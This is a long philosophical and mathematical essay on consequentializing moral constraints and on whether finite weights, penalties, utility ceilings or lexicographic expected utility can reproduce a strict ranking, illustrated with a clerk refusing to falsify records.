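Dreier gave a simple recipe for consequentializing a theory in *Structures of normative theories* (1993). We take whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant and count them as part of the act's outcome. If promise-breaking is wrong, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the constraint is absolute, Dreier gives "a lexically prior negative weight to promise-breaking", which is a strict ranking. Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that the method works for any plausible theory.

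People have different motives for doing this. Portmore is drawn to consequentialism because it seems odd to forbid a person to do what would best achieve the aims she ought to have. Yet utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, permits killing an innocent person for a small gain in total pleasure. Portmore hopes to avoid such verdicts while keeping the idea that attracts him, by ranking outcomes according to what the agent herself ought to prefer, which need not be what is best from everyone's point of view.

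In the clerk's case, he could argue that she has a special responsibility for her own entries, and so ought to blame herself more for making one false entry than for failing to prevent five by other people. It would then make sense for her to prefer the outcome in which she keeps her own records honest. This gives some reason to count her violations differently, beyond the fact that doing so gives the right answer. It does less to explain why she should refuse to make one false entry today to prevent five of her own on Friday, because she is responsible for all six.

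Dreier compares a theory and its consequentialized version to the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. He argues that if every plausible theory can take either form, the division between consequentialists and their opponents matters little.

Others simply want to use decision theory. Seth Lazar believes in duties that do not depend on producing the best outcome, but he represents them with a ranking so that he can work out what they require when information is imperfect. For the clerk and her unread form, he would first look for values that reproduce her duties when she knows all the facts, then use those values to calculate what she should do about a 1% risk. He need not believe that these values explain why falsifying records is wrong. Schroeder argues that none of the arguments for consequentializing threatens a committed opponent of consequentialism. He adds that the failure of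 these arguments has implications for fields such as economics and decision theory, which sometimes represent other moral theories this way.

Paul Hurley goes further in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, denying that the recipe works even for Kant's or Aristotle's ethics. In his view, if it leaves out features important to those theories, its verdicts no longer match theirs, and if it includes them, it is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism.

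### If anything can go into the outcome

Hurley's second possibility is an old worry about both utility and ethics. If we can include "I lied" in an outcome and give it any value we like, then whatever a person does, we can find a utility function that she maximised by doing it. If she lies, we can say she valued the gain more than honesty, and if she refuses, we can say the reverse. We learn nothing about how people choose, or how they should, from a theory that fits every possible choice.

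Brown thinks consequentialism escapes this charge because some theories cannot be consequentialized. Even if "the good" means "the thing that ought to be maximised", the claim that we ought to maximise it is not trivial, because there may be no such thing. He compares the claim to the eighteenth-century theory that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston. That theory is false because no such substance exists, even though it sounds empty if "phlogiston" means "the substance released by burning".

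This reply depends on keeping the outcomes fixed. Brown's condition of dominance loses its force if we may redescribe an outcome whenever the available options change. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome showed how redescription can rescue a person who seems to have circular preferences. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. Maurice says he has not contradicted himself, because staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome.

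If every such distinction is allowable, nobody can break the axiom of transitivity in practice. Broome answers that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice therefore has to show that missing a chance to go mountaineering gives him a reason to value an evening at home less. If it doesn't, rationality requires him to be indifferent between an evening at home with the missed chance and one without it, and his preferences really are circular.

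The clerk passes Broome's test easily. She has an intelligible reason to prefer 500 that her department earned honestly to 500 that it gained from a false entry, so we may treat these as different outcomes. Another clerk might take bribes on even dates and refuse them on odd ones, saying that to her "a false entry on an odd date" is a separate and terrible outcome. Unless she has a reason to care about the date, Broome would not let her divide the outcomes that way.

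Not everyone accepts that reason can determine what a person should care about. Broome argued against what he called moderate Humeanism, the view that a rational agent needs coherent preferences but can otherwise prefer anything. He thought this view unstable because, without some limit on how outcomes may be redescribed, coherence rules out nothing a person might actually do. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies that standard decision theory starts from a description that already captures everything the agent finds relevant, so it doesn't address whether that description is legitimate. On this view, if the clerk with the odd dates sincerely cares about them, they belong in the description of her outcomes.

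Even on Mamou's view, the theory can have some content if we fix the description in advance. If we describe the clerk as ranking false entries strictly below everything else, she must refuse every bribe to fit that description. If she takes 5 million, we were wrong about her, and we may not save the description by inventing a special outcome called "a false entry for 5 million". Broome's limit also excludes strange values that a person holds consistently, but it requires an independent account of which differences are worth caring about. If the only reason to care about a false entry is that falsifying records is wrong, we need the norm before we can construct the ranking, so the ranking cannot explain the norm.

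### The same verdicts for different reasons

So far, a clerk who promotes honesty and one who honours it have acted differently, at least when one false entry would prevent several others. Even if we adjusted the ranking until the two acted alike in every possible case, they could still have different reasons. In W. V. Quine's standard example of this point, every creature with a heart also has kidneys, and vice versa. The terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" then pick out the same animals but don't mean the same thing.

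A clerk who refuses to falsify a record may explain that the public has a right to the truth, or that she gave her word when she took the job. A ranking that puts her false entries last would predict the refusal but, like Sen's "as if" preferences, would not describe her reason for it.

The recipe also works in reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes "Kantianizing" utilitarianism by assuming that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. The result matches every utilitarian verdict, but few people would conclude that Bentham was a Kantian. So matching verdicts alone can't settle which of two theories gives the real reason.

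The early twentieth-century philosophers E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that even if a broken promise is bad, it is bad because breaking promises is wrong. On their view, consequentializers reverse the explanation when they derive the wrongness from the badness. Portmore answers that reasons to act come from reasons to prefer certain outcomes, so the explanation has to start with the preference.

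Stephen Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, argues that constraints of this kind are incompatible with a certain conception of reasons for action. Christopher Howard raises a related objection, using a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The natural reason to refuse is that the sixth person has a value that forbids using him as a mere means. But if you refuse because of a preference about outcomes, Howard objects, you seem to be acting on a self-indulgent wish to keep your own hands clean. Consequentializers reply that the victim's value can explain why you ought to have that preference, and the preference can then explain why killing him is wrong. This answers the charge of self-indulgence, but someone who already accepts that the victim's value forbids using him doesn't obviously need a ranking of outcomes to explain why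 killing him is wrong.

People who agree completely about outcomes can still disagree about what to do. Frank Jackson imagines that wonderful things will happen if he raises both arms, dreadful things if he raises only the left, and tolerable things if he raises neither. He is free to raise both, but he knows he won't raise the right if he raises the left. Some philosophers say he ought to raise his left arm, because that is part of the best thing he could do. Others say he ought not to, because he would then raise only the left and dreadful things would happen. This counts against Dreier's comparison with temperature scales, since a complete ranking of outcomes does not always determine which acts are right.

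### Reasons that exclude or silence others

All the rankings described so far place the norm and the money on the same list, with the norm higher up. Some philosophers think norms work differently.

Joseph Raz, in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), argued that rules, orders and promises often give people what he called exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. Suppose the clerk's supervisor tells her to handle claims in the order they arrive. This gives her a reason to take the oldest claim first, and also a reason not to act on her own opinion about which claim would bring in the most money. She may still think, perhaps rightly, that a later claim would bring in more, but the instruction was meant to replace her judgment on that point.

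An exclusionary reason need not outweigh the reasons it excludes, and it excludes only some of the reasons that bear on a choice. It can therefore lead to choices that fixed weights cannot reproduce. Suppose that, without any instruction, the clerk would rather handle a claim worth 500 to her department than spare a frail claimant a long wait. Under the instruction to take claims in order, she ignores the 500. But the instruction was never meant to cover frail claimants, so she lets one go to the front of the queue. With fixed weights, the instruction would have to outweigh the money, the money would have to outweigh the wait, and the wait would have to outweigh the instruction, which is impossible. We can still build a ranking by treating "500 gained against instructions" as a separate outcome, but only if we already know which reasons the instruction excludes.

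John McDowell made a more radical proposal in *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978). He thought that when a virtuous person sees clearly what a situation requires, opposing reasons are silenced. In those circumstances they aren't reasons for her at all, not even outweighed ones. A clerk with a strict ranking still counts the 500 in favour of falsifying, although it can never outweigh the higher-ranked value, whereas a virtuous clerk in McDowell's sense sees nothing in favour of falsifying.

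The two clerks would refuse the same bribes, but the clerk with the ranking might regret the lost money and have to resist temptation, while the virtuous clerk would not. McDowell's account fits small bribes better than large sacrifices. If the clerk loses her home because she refused a bribe, it is hard to believe that keeping her home gave her no reason to accept it. With a strict ranking, she can say that she had a strong reason to accept and was still right to refuse.

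Kant's view doesn't fit easily with a ranking of desires either. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he described a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price because it is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but duty is not his motive. Kant said much the same of people who help others because they enjoy it. A clerk who was honest only because she preferred honesty would lose her reason to be honest when that desire faded, whereas a clerk who followed a categorical imperative would still have one.

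Kant distinguished price from dignity in the *Groundwork*. Something has a price if an equivalent could replace it, and dignity if nothing could. A strict ranking captures part of this idea, because no amount of money makes up for a loss in the higher value. But it still permits exchanges within the higher value. It allows one false entry if that prevents five, and a utilitarianism of rights allows one person's death if that prevents two others. Kant thought of dignity as belonging to each person, so he would not have accepted exchanging one life for two.

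Kant comes closest to a ranking in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), where he wrote that good and bad people both care about morality and their own happiness, but differ in which one they make a condition for pursuing the other. The good person pursues happiness only as far as morality allows. This resembles the constraints that Sen's agent imposes on herself.

### Other people's compliance

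If the clerk's norm is an imperative for her, we can also ask what she should want others to do. Suppose she learns that a colleague is about to make one false entry, which will prevent five false entries elsewhere. She believes he ought not to make it. Should she hope that he doesn't?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell distinguishes two answers that a deontologist, someone who believes in duties like these, could give. A quiet deontologist thinks the constraint applies only to the person about to act. The clerk should therefore hope that her colleague goes ahead, since one false entry is better than five, even though he would be acting wrongly. A robust deontologist thinks everyone should want the constraint to be respected, so the clerk should hope that he refuses.

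On the quiet view, the clerk would, oddly, have to be disappointed whenever other people did the right thing in such cases, and she would have little reason to persuade them to share her principles. She could answer that in real offices a false entry rarely prevents five others, so it is still best to encourage everybody to be honest. That is a sensible reason to teach the norm, but it concerns the results of compliance and does not show that she values her colleague's compliance for its own sake.

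The robust view avoids this, and it fits well with the idea that constraints protect people and are not only about keeping one's own hands clean. Chappell argues that it leads to a contradiction. His example concerns killings, but we can follow the argument with four possible histories of the office:

- **Five:** the colleague refuses, and five other people falsify records.
- **One:** he makes one false entry and prevents the five.
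- **Failed:** he makes one false entry to prevent the five, but the plan fails and they happen anyway.
- **Six:** six people falsify records for no good reason.

A robust deontologist prefers Five to One, or is at least free to. Once the colleague has made his entry, it matters a great deal whether his plan works, because success means five fewer false entries. One is therefore better than Failed by more than a single false entry could account for. Failed is no worse than Six, because both contain six false entries and one of those in Failed had a decent purpose. It follows that Five is better than Six by more than a single false entry could account for, even though they differ by exactly one false entry.

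Chappell concludes that deontology is either quiet or false, and he recommends giving up constraints as fundamental principles. A robust deontologist could instead deny that one ranking has to cover all four histories. While her colleague is still deciding, she might hope that he refuses, and if he goes ahead, she might hope from then on that he succeeds. But her hopes would then change with the moment, as the clerk's own utilities did when they counted only a false entry made now. She could also deny that Failed is as good as Six, on the grounds that breaking a norm as a means to an end is a special kind of wrong. That wrong would have to be very serious to close a gap of almost five entries, which is hard to believe when the alternative is six people falsifying records for nothing.

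In *Agent-neutral deontology*, Tom Dougherty (2011) argues that some versions of deontology do not tell each person to have a special concern with her own acts, although most philosophers think deontologists must. If he is right, the clerk's refusal to falsify records doesn't by itself show whether she has a special concern for her own honesty.

We could find out by giving her the chance to lock the file before her colleague makes his entry, assuming that locking it is honest, free and within her job. A robust deontologist would have a reason to lock it, while a quiet one would have a reason to leave it open, unless she also had a norm against standing by while others break the rules.

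## When does a steep but finite weighting act like a strict ranking?

Suppose the clerk sets the cost of a false entry at 100,000, when most of the offers she gets are in the hundreds. Write W for that cost, g for the money an act would bring in, and p for the probability that the act puts a false entry on the record. Refusing brings in nothing and risks nothing, so it scores 0. The act scores g − p × W, and she refuses exactly when that is below zero:

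p × W > g

| Offer | Gain (g) | Chance of a false entry (p) | Expected cost (p × W) | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsify a record | 500 | certain | 100,000 | refuses |
| Sign the form | 500 | 1% | 1,000 | refuses |
| Sign a safer form | 500 | 0.1% | 100 | signs |
| Falsify a record | 200,000 | certain | 100,000 | falsifies |

When she signs the safer form, she still counts the risk as a loss of 100, but the gain of 500 outweighs it. For that gain, she would sign as long as the risk was below 0.5%.

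Her weight W acts like a strict ranking only if the gains she can be offered have an upper limit and the risk of a violation has a lower limit above zero. If nobody can offer her more than 50,000 and accepting always leads to a violation, her W of 100,000 is enough. If the same offers can come with risks as low as 0.1%, she needs a W above 50 million to refuse them all. In general, W has to exceed the largest possible gain divided by the smallest risk she could face.

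Often every option carries some risk, and then only the difference between the risks matters. Suppose she must sign one of two forms. One brings in 500 with a 1% chance of a false entry, and the other brings in 700 with a 1.1% chance. The extra risk lowers her expected utility by 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 and the extra gain raises it by 200, so she signs the riskier form. If such differences can be as small as we like, no finite W makes her choose the safer form every time. The continuity axiom requires her to accept such a trade at some probability, while a strict ranking forbids it.

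### Weights for several values

Suppose the clerk judges each way of handling a case by whether it is honest, protects confidences, is on time and is cheap, in that order of importance. She gives 8, 4, 2 and 1 points respectively for passing these tests. A method that is honest but fails every other test scores 8, and a dishonest one that passes the other three scores 7. Among equally honest methods, protecting confidences is worth 4 points, and the last two tests together are worth only 3. The sixteen possible combinations get the scores 0 to 15, in the same order as a strict ranking would put them, just as the binary number 1000 (eight) is larger than 0111 (seven).

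In *Fast, frugal and fit* (2002), a paper on simple methods for comparing pairs of options, the psychologists Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved that weights on yes-or-no criteria reproduce a strict ranking if each weight exceeds the sum of all those below it. Such weights are called noncompensatory, because success on all the lower criteria cannot compensate for failure on a higher one. Weights of 8, 5, 3 and 1 don't meet this condition, even though each exceeds the next. If honesty has the weight of 8, a dishonest method that passes the other three tests scores 9 and beats an honest one that fails them.

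Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, extended the rule to criteria with any finite number of levels. They proved that a weighted sum reproduces a strict ranking if and only if, for every criterion k,

wₖ × (smallest step on k) > the sum, over all lower criteria j, of wⱼ × (full range of j)

To act like a strict ranking, a finite weighting must make the smallest possible improvement on a higher criterion worth more than the largest possible improvement on everything below it. Suppose three criteria each have the levels 0, 10 and 99. The smallest step is 10 and the full range is 99. If the lowest weight is 1, the middle weight must be above 99 / 10 = 9.9. If we set the middle weight at 10, the top weight must be above 9.9 × (10 + 1) = 108.9.

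Many sets of weights meet this condition, so Kohli and Jedidi warn against reading their sizes as how much a person values each criterion. The weights 8, 4, 2, 1 and the weights 1,000, 4, 2, 1 put the clerk's sixteen combinations in the same order, but they can rank lotteries differently. Suppose one method has an even chance of being honest and fails every other test, while another is certainly dishonest and passes the other three. The second method scores 7 under either set of weights. The first has an expected score of 4 when the top weight is 8 and 500 when it is 1,000, so it ranks higher only with the larger weight. Weights that match a strict ranking when the clerk knows the outcomes may therefore lead her to give up a good chance of honesty for a few lesser advantages when she doesn't.

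### Finite lists and linear programs

For any finite list of options with certain outcomes, some finite weight gives the same choices as a strict ranking. A weight W on the higher value is large enough if it exceeds the largest gap in the lower value divided by the smallest gap between two different levels of the higher value. If the clerk counts false entries in whole numbers and her options never differ by more than 50,000 in money, a W of 50,001 is enough. With more than two values, we set the weights one at a time, starting from the lowest value.

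*A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) uses this method to put completing as much work as possible strictly before saving on routes. The weight on completed work is a computed value plus 1, and the added 1 keeps the order strict.

If there are infinitely many options, the smallest gap may be zero and this argument fails. Linear programs are an exception. In a linear program, someone chooses quantities, such as hours of work, to make a weighted total as large or as small as possible, subject to limits on other weighted totals. The available choices form a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. If there is a best choice and the shape has corners, at least one corner is among the best, so comparing the corners is enough.

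Operations researchers have studied this question since at least the early 1980s. Hanif Sherali and Allen Soyster's *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983) examines how strict ("preemptive") rankings relate to weighted sums. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026), Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues credit Sherali with proving that suitable weights exist for linear programs and giving two ways to construct them. They also note that some other problems have no suitable finite weights.

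Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, worked out how large the weights need to be. Suppose there are three objectives with whole-number coefficients, and we give them the weights N², N and 1. The weighted sum has the same best choices as the strict ranking whenever

N ≥ 3 × Δ × c

Here c is the largest sum of the absolute values of any one objective's coefficients. Δ is the largest absolute value of the determinant of any square submatrix of the constraint coefficients.

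The proof relies on a limited set of moves. From any choice that is not the best, at least one improving move changes every quantity by a whole number no larger than Δ. Any objective that such a move affects therefore changes by at least 1 and at most N/3. With N = 30, a gain of 1 on the top objective is worth 900 points. The move can lose at most 10 × 30 = 300 points on the middle objective and 10 points on the lowest, so the gain always outweighs the losses.

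Earlier bounds depended on the limits, such as the number of hours available, but this one depends only on the coefficients, so a department could change its budget or working hours and keep the same weights.

Even when suitable weights exist, they can be enormous. *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* (2025) gives an example in which n people are matched with n jobs. Everyone starts with a job worth 1 to them. If two neighbours in the line swap, one gets a job worth n and the other gets nothing. A weighted sum favours the original matching only if each person's weight is at least n − 1 times the next person's. With ten people, the first person's weight must be at least 9⁹, or about 387 million, times the last person's. In the original matching, nobody can gain without someone else losing. It need not come from a strict ranking, but the example shows how quickly the necessary weights can multiply.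 With weights this large, a computer's rounding tolerance can affect the answer.

### Penalties and shadow prices

The necessary weight can also be small if breaking a norm gains little. We can adapt an example from Hajieghrary and colleagues to the clerk's overtime. An hour on grant applications brings her department 200, an hour collecting fees brings in 100, and she could do up to ten hours of each. Her higher norm limits her total overtime to eight hours, and her lower norm limits overtime on grants to three hours. If she ranks both norms strictly above money, she spends three hours on grants and five on fees, which brings in 1,100.

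The shadow price of a limit is how much the best result would improve if we relaxed the limit by one unit. If she were allowed nine hours of overtime, she could spend one more hour on fees and bring in 1,200, so the shadow price of the higher norm is 100. If she were allowed four hours on grants, she would swap an hour of fees for an hour of grants and again bring in 1,200, so the shadow price of the lower norm is also 100.

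Now suppose she replaces each norm with a penalty for every hour over the limit. If both penalties are above 100, she makes the same choice as before. If both are 50, she works extra hours, because each one brings in at least 100 and carries a smaller penalty. Mathematicians call a finite penalty exact when it leads to the same choice as the constraint it replaces. A penalty proportional to the violation is exact only if its rate is above the shadow price.

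A penalty of 101 for each norm is enough, even though one norm ranks above the other. She can keep both at once, so only their weights against money matter. When the norms conflict, their weights relative to each other also matter.

Hajieghrary and colleagues studied such weights in simulations of automated driving, in which a planner put safety rules first, then legal rules, then comfort. A common rule of thumb is to separate the weights widely, for example 100 to 10 to 1. The researchers could calculate suitable weights for eleven kinds of driving scenario, and in nine of them the weights were equal or close to 2 to 1 to 1. In a separate check, they found two kinds of scenario where the comfort weight had to be at least about 89, while the rule of thumb set it at 10. That was too low relative to the car's other goals, even though the safety and legal rules had plenty of weight over comfort.

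In simulations, weights that reproduced the strict ranking at one moment often failed soon afterwards. In one episode, the researchers recalculated suitable weights every tenth of a second, and the weights still worked at the next step in only 9 of 82 cases. That result comes from a single episode, but the coarser measurements agree with it. No single set of weights worked at every moment in any of the fourteen kinds of scenario sampled. The weights tended to fail when different rules became binding. Sugishita and Carvalho could promise lasting weights because they changed only the limits and kept the coefficients fixed, whereas a moving car keeps meeting new constraints.

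The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. Suppose the clerk minds a little overtime hardly at all and a lot of it very much, so that her penalty is w times the square of the extra hours, e. She can earn 100 for each extra hour she spends on fees, so she chooses e to maximise

100 × e − w × e²

The best choice is e = 50/w. If w is 50, she works an extra hour, and if w is 5,000, she works an extra 36 seconds. However large w is, she never stops exactly at the limit, because the first moments of overtime bring in money and incur almost no penalty. Hajieghrary and colleagues proved that, under certain regularity conditions, squared penalties leave the limit violated at every finite weight if the limit has a positive shadow price. The violation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/w.

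Reluctance can work like a command if a person minds any breach by at least a fixed amount. They can then refuse even very small breaches, as long as the gain stays below that amount. If their unease instead starts at zero and grows smoothly with the size of the breach, they will keep committing very small breaches whenever the gain outweighs the unease.

A fixed penalty fails, however, if the violation stops growing while the gain grows without limit. Sugishita and Carvalho give an example with two players. The first picks a number u, which she wants to be as low as possible. The second then picks the lowest number v that is at least u and at least −1. If v must not fall below 0, the first player's best choice is u = 0. Suppose we replace this rule with a penalty of M for each unit by which v falls below 0. Since v never goes below −1, the penalty never exceeds M, but the first player can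 gain without limit by lowering u. No finite M deters her, just as no finite penalty for a false entry would deter the clerk if bribes could grow forever. The example also contradicts a published theorem on such penalties, which left out the assumption that gains are limited.

### A trade-off with a curved edge

Finite weights can fail even when both values are bounded and there is no risk. Suppose x measures how accurate the clerk's records are and y how quickly she finishes them. She can choose any combination in which

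x ≤ 1 − y²

If she maximises accuracy first and speed second, she chooses x = 1, which leaves y = 0. Now suppose she gives accuracy a finite weight M and maximises M × x + y. She will choose a point on the edge, where x = 1 − y², so her score is

M × (1 − y²) + y

The slope of this score with respect to y is 1 − 2My, which is zero when y = 1/(2M). With M = 100, she chooses y = 0.005 and x = 0.999975. With M = 1,000,000, she chooses y = 0.0000005. A larger M brings her closer to the strict answer, but she does not reach it at any finite M.

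This happens because the edge is flat at the point of perfect accuracy. Giving up 0.0001 in accuracy gains her 0.01 in speed, a rate of 100 to 1. Giving up only 0.000001 gains her 0.001, a rate of 1,000 to 1. The rate keeps rising as the sacrifice shrinks, so for any M, some sacrifice is small enough to be worth making. The shadow price of perfect accuracy is therefore infinite, and no finite weight can exceed it. If the edge were straight, with x ≤ 1 − y and y at least 0, gaining a unit of speed would mean giving up a unit of accuracy, and any M above 1 would give the strict answer.

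If the clerk cares about the accuracy of the records, 0.999975 is as good as perfect for almost any purpose. But if her norm is never to give up accuracy for speed, she breaks it at every finite weight.

### Putting a ceiling on the lower value

So far we have given the higher value a larger weight. We can instead keep its weight modest and cap the total the lower value can reach. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend moral absolutism, the view that no number of lesser moral considerations can outweigh certain others. Critics had argued that absolutism could not deal with risk, but Lazar and Lee-Stronach reply that it can do so using orthodox expected-utility theory.

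Smith credits them with the idea of a ceiling and illustrates it with headaches and a death. One headache has a disutility of 1, two have a total of 1.5, three have a total of 1.75, and each further headache adds half as much as the one before. The total approaches 2 but never reaches it. If a death has a disutility of 2, no number of headaches is as bad as one certain death, although every disutility is finite.

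This changes when the death is only a risk. Four headaches have a total disutility of 1.875, while a 90% risk of death has an expected disutility of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An agent who minimises expected disutility would therefore accept the 90% risk to prevent four headaches, and even a 49% risk to prevent one.

We can avoid these results by assigning the death a greater disutility. If its disutility is 2,000 and that of all the headaches together stays below 2, no number of headaches justifies a 0.1% risk of death. At a risk of 0.05%, the expected disutility of death is 1, so preventing two headaches justifies the risk. The threshold is the upper limit on the headaches' total disutility divided by the disutility of a death. Above this risk, the agent acts as if life came strictly first, and below it she makes ordinary trade-offs. This may suit people who would never accept a serious risk of death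 to prevent headaches but who let others drive to the pharmacy for aspirin. They still have to choose the threshold, because the theory doesn't specify it.

Smith objects that this method places different values on different people's wellbeing. In his series, the first headache adds 1 to the total, the fourth adds 0.125 and the tenth adds about 0.002. A defender could answer that no particular person counts for less, since the total depends only on how many people suffer. But curing one person is still worth about 500 times less if nine others have headaches than if she is the only one. Her headache hurts just as much in either case, so she could fairly complain.

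The answer can also depend on how we group people. Suppose two doctors each have four patients with headaches. If each doctor counts only her own patients, the two totals add up to 3.75, which is more than the harm of a death in Smith's example, but if they count all eight patients together, the total is about 1.99, which is less than that harm.

A ceiling is easier to accept for money, because many people care less about each extra pound as they get richer. Suppose the clerk still counts a false entry as a loss of 100,000, but no amount of money is worth more than 90,000 to her. She now refuses to falsify a record for 200,000 or any other sum. She would still sign a form with an 80% chance of a false entry if it brought in enough money. She would refuse the form with a 1% chance, however much money it brought in, only if her ceiling were no more than 1,000.

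Such a low ceiling would also affect choices that have nothing to do with honesty. Suppose she values a sum of money m at

900 × m / (m + 900)

which never reaches 900. A million is then worth about 899.2 to her and ten million about 899.9. Given two honest ways to raise money for her department, she would prefer a certain million to a 99.9% chance of ten million. A clerk who ranks honesty strictly above money need not be so cautious, because when her options are equally honest she can value money in whatever way she likes.

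## Can expected-utility theory represent a strict ranking?

A clerk with a finite weighting will take some risk of a false entry for any gain in money, as long as the risk is small enough. A clerk with a strict ranking refuses any such risk, however small, so no assignment of ordinary numbers to outcomes describes her preferences among lotteries. Lists of numbers do describe them, and each number is still an expected utility.

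### Why one number is not enough

Suppose the clerk applies her ranking to risks as well as to certainties. She always prefers the option with the smaller chance of a false entry, and she considers money only when the chances are equal. She ranks three outcomes from best to worst: her department gets 500 honestly, it gets nothing, or she makes a false entry.

The continuity axiom requires some lottery between the honest 500 and the false entry to be exactly as good to her as getting nothing. No probability makes her indifferent. She would rather get nothing than accept any chance of a false entry, however small, and a lottery with no such chance is a certain 500, which she prefers to getting nothing.

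For a clerk with a steep weighting, the point of indifference moves towards zero as the disutility of a false entry rises, but no finite disutility makes it zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that an agent who violates continuity cannot be maximising the expected value of any real-valued utility function.

Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that when a strict ranking covers all pairs (h, l) of real numbers, we can't assign each pair a real number so that better pairs always get higher numbers. This is true even if the numbers don't have to be expected utilities. Dean's lecture notes *Utility Maximization 2* give a short version of the argument.

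Suppose there were such a function u. For every level h of the higher value, u(h, 2) is greater than u(h, 1), leaving a gap between them on the number line. For any higher level h′, u(h′, 1) is greater than u(h, 2), so the gaps for different levels never overlap. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so we could pick a different fraction for each real number h. We can write all the fractions in one endless list, so we could then list all the real numbers too. No list can contain all the real numbers, so u cannot exist.

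This argument needs h to vary continuously. If the clerk has only four possible outcomes, we can number them from 4 for the best down to 1 for the worst. Dean shows that we can do the same for any outcomes that we can write in an endless list, because there is always room to fit the next number between two others. If n is the number of false entries and m is a sum of money that is never negative, we can even use a formula:

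−n + m / (m + 1)

The second term puts a ceiling of 1 on the value of money, like the earlier ceiling on headaches.

A ceiling fails once lotteries are included, because money can still outweigh a small enough risk of a false entry. A different formula would not help. The chance of a false entry can take any value from 0 to 1, which gives Debreu's argument the continuous quantity it needs. For every chance below 1, we would need a separate gap between a lottery that brings in nothing if no false entry occurs and one that brings in 500. So no real-valued function, whether or not it is an expected utility, ranks all of the clerk's lotteries correctly.

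### Why minus infinity fails

If no finite number is low enough for the worst outcome, we might try minus infinity. Suppose three medicines relieve the same pain, and their risks of killing the patient are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If death has a utility of minus infinity, the expected utility of the first medicine is

0.2 × (−∞) + 0.8 × (the utility of relief) = −∞

The other two medicines also have an expected utility of minus infinity, because any positive fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite. All three are therefore ranked as equally good, and no better than certain death. A patient who puts survival above everything else should strongly prefer the third medicine, but this representation makes her indifferent to how likely she is to die. Since nearly everything people do carries some risk of death, it would make her indifferent between nearly all her options.

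Assigning a false entry a utility of minus infinity also violates the independence axiom. The clerk prefers an honest entry to a false one, so by independence she should prefer a coin toss between the two to a certain false entry. But the coin toss also has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the two options tie. A strict ranking of risks violates continuity but satisfies independence, so this representation violates an axiom unnecessarily.

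### Lists of expected utilities

Melvin Hausner found a better representation in 1954. Instead of one number, each outcome gets a list of numbers. For the clerk, two are enough. An honest outcome that brings in m has the utility (0, m), and a false entry that brings in m has the utility (−1, m). To evaluate a lottery, we average each entry of the list separately. A form that brings in 500 and has a 1% chance of being false scores

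0.99 × (0, 500) + 0.01 × (−1, 500) = (−0.01, 500)

We then compare options from the first entry down, as in a dictionary.

| Option | Expected utility | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Sign a form with a 0.1% risk | (−0.001, 500) | 2 |
| Sign a form with a 1% risk | (−0.01, 500) | 3 |
| Falsify a record | (−1, 500) | 4 |

The same method separates the three medicines. Let death have the utility (−1, 0) and survival with r hours of relief the utility (0, r). Suppose the riskiest medicine gives ten hours of relief, the middle one five, and the safest two. Their expected utilities are (−0.2, 8), (−0.01, 4.95) and roughly (−0.00000001, 2). The safest medicine is the best of the three, although it gives the least relief. If two medicines were equally risky, the patient would take the more effective one. Taking no medicine has expected utility (0, 0), which ranks above all three.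 Ranking survival strictly first therefore rules out a painkiller with a one-in-a-hundred-million risk of death. Many people will find this hard to accept, but the list represents the ranking accurately.

Hausner proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if they can be represented by lists of expected utilities, compared at the first entry where the lists differ. This is called lexicographic expected utility theory. If her preferences also satisfy continuity, one entry is enough, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Hausner's theorem doesn't settle whether a rational agent may violate continuity.

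Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, state the theorem for a finite number of outcomes. With n outcomes, the agent needs at most n − 1 entries. They also point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern had already mentioned lexicographic utility in their book.

### Finding the entries one at a time

Blume and colleagues sketch a proof, following the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, that shows where the entries come from. We can apply it to the clerk's three outcomes: a false entry, an honest 500, and nothing. Let f be the chance of a false entry and g the chance of an honest 500. The chance of nothing is then 1 − f − g, so f and g describe a lottery completely, and we can plot each lottery as a point with f on the horizontal axis and g on the vertical axis.

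We can then draw a change from one lottery to another as an arrow. Independence implies that whether an arrow is an improvement depends only on its direction, not on where it starts. If two arrows are improvements, so is the arrow we get by following one and then the other.

For the strict clerk, any arrow that points even slightly to the left is an improvement, because it lowers the chance of a false entry. An arrow that points straight up is also an improvement, because it leaves that chance unchanged and raises the chance of 500. A theorem of geometry guarantees that there is a straight line through the starting point with no improving arrows on one side of it. Only the vertical line has this property. If we tilted it at all, some arrows that point slightly to the left would fall on the side that should have no improving arrows.

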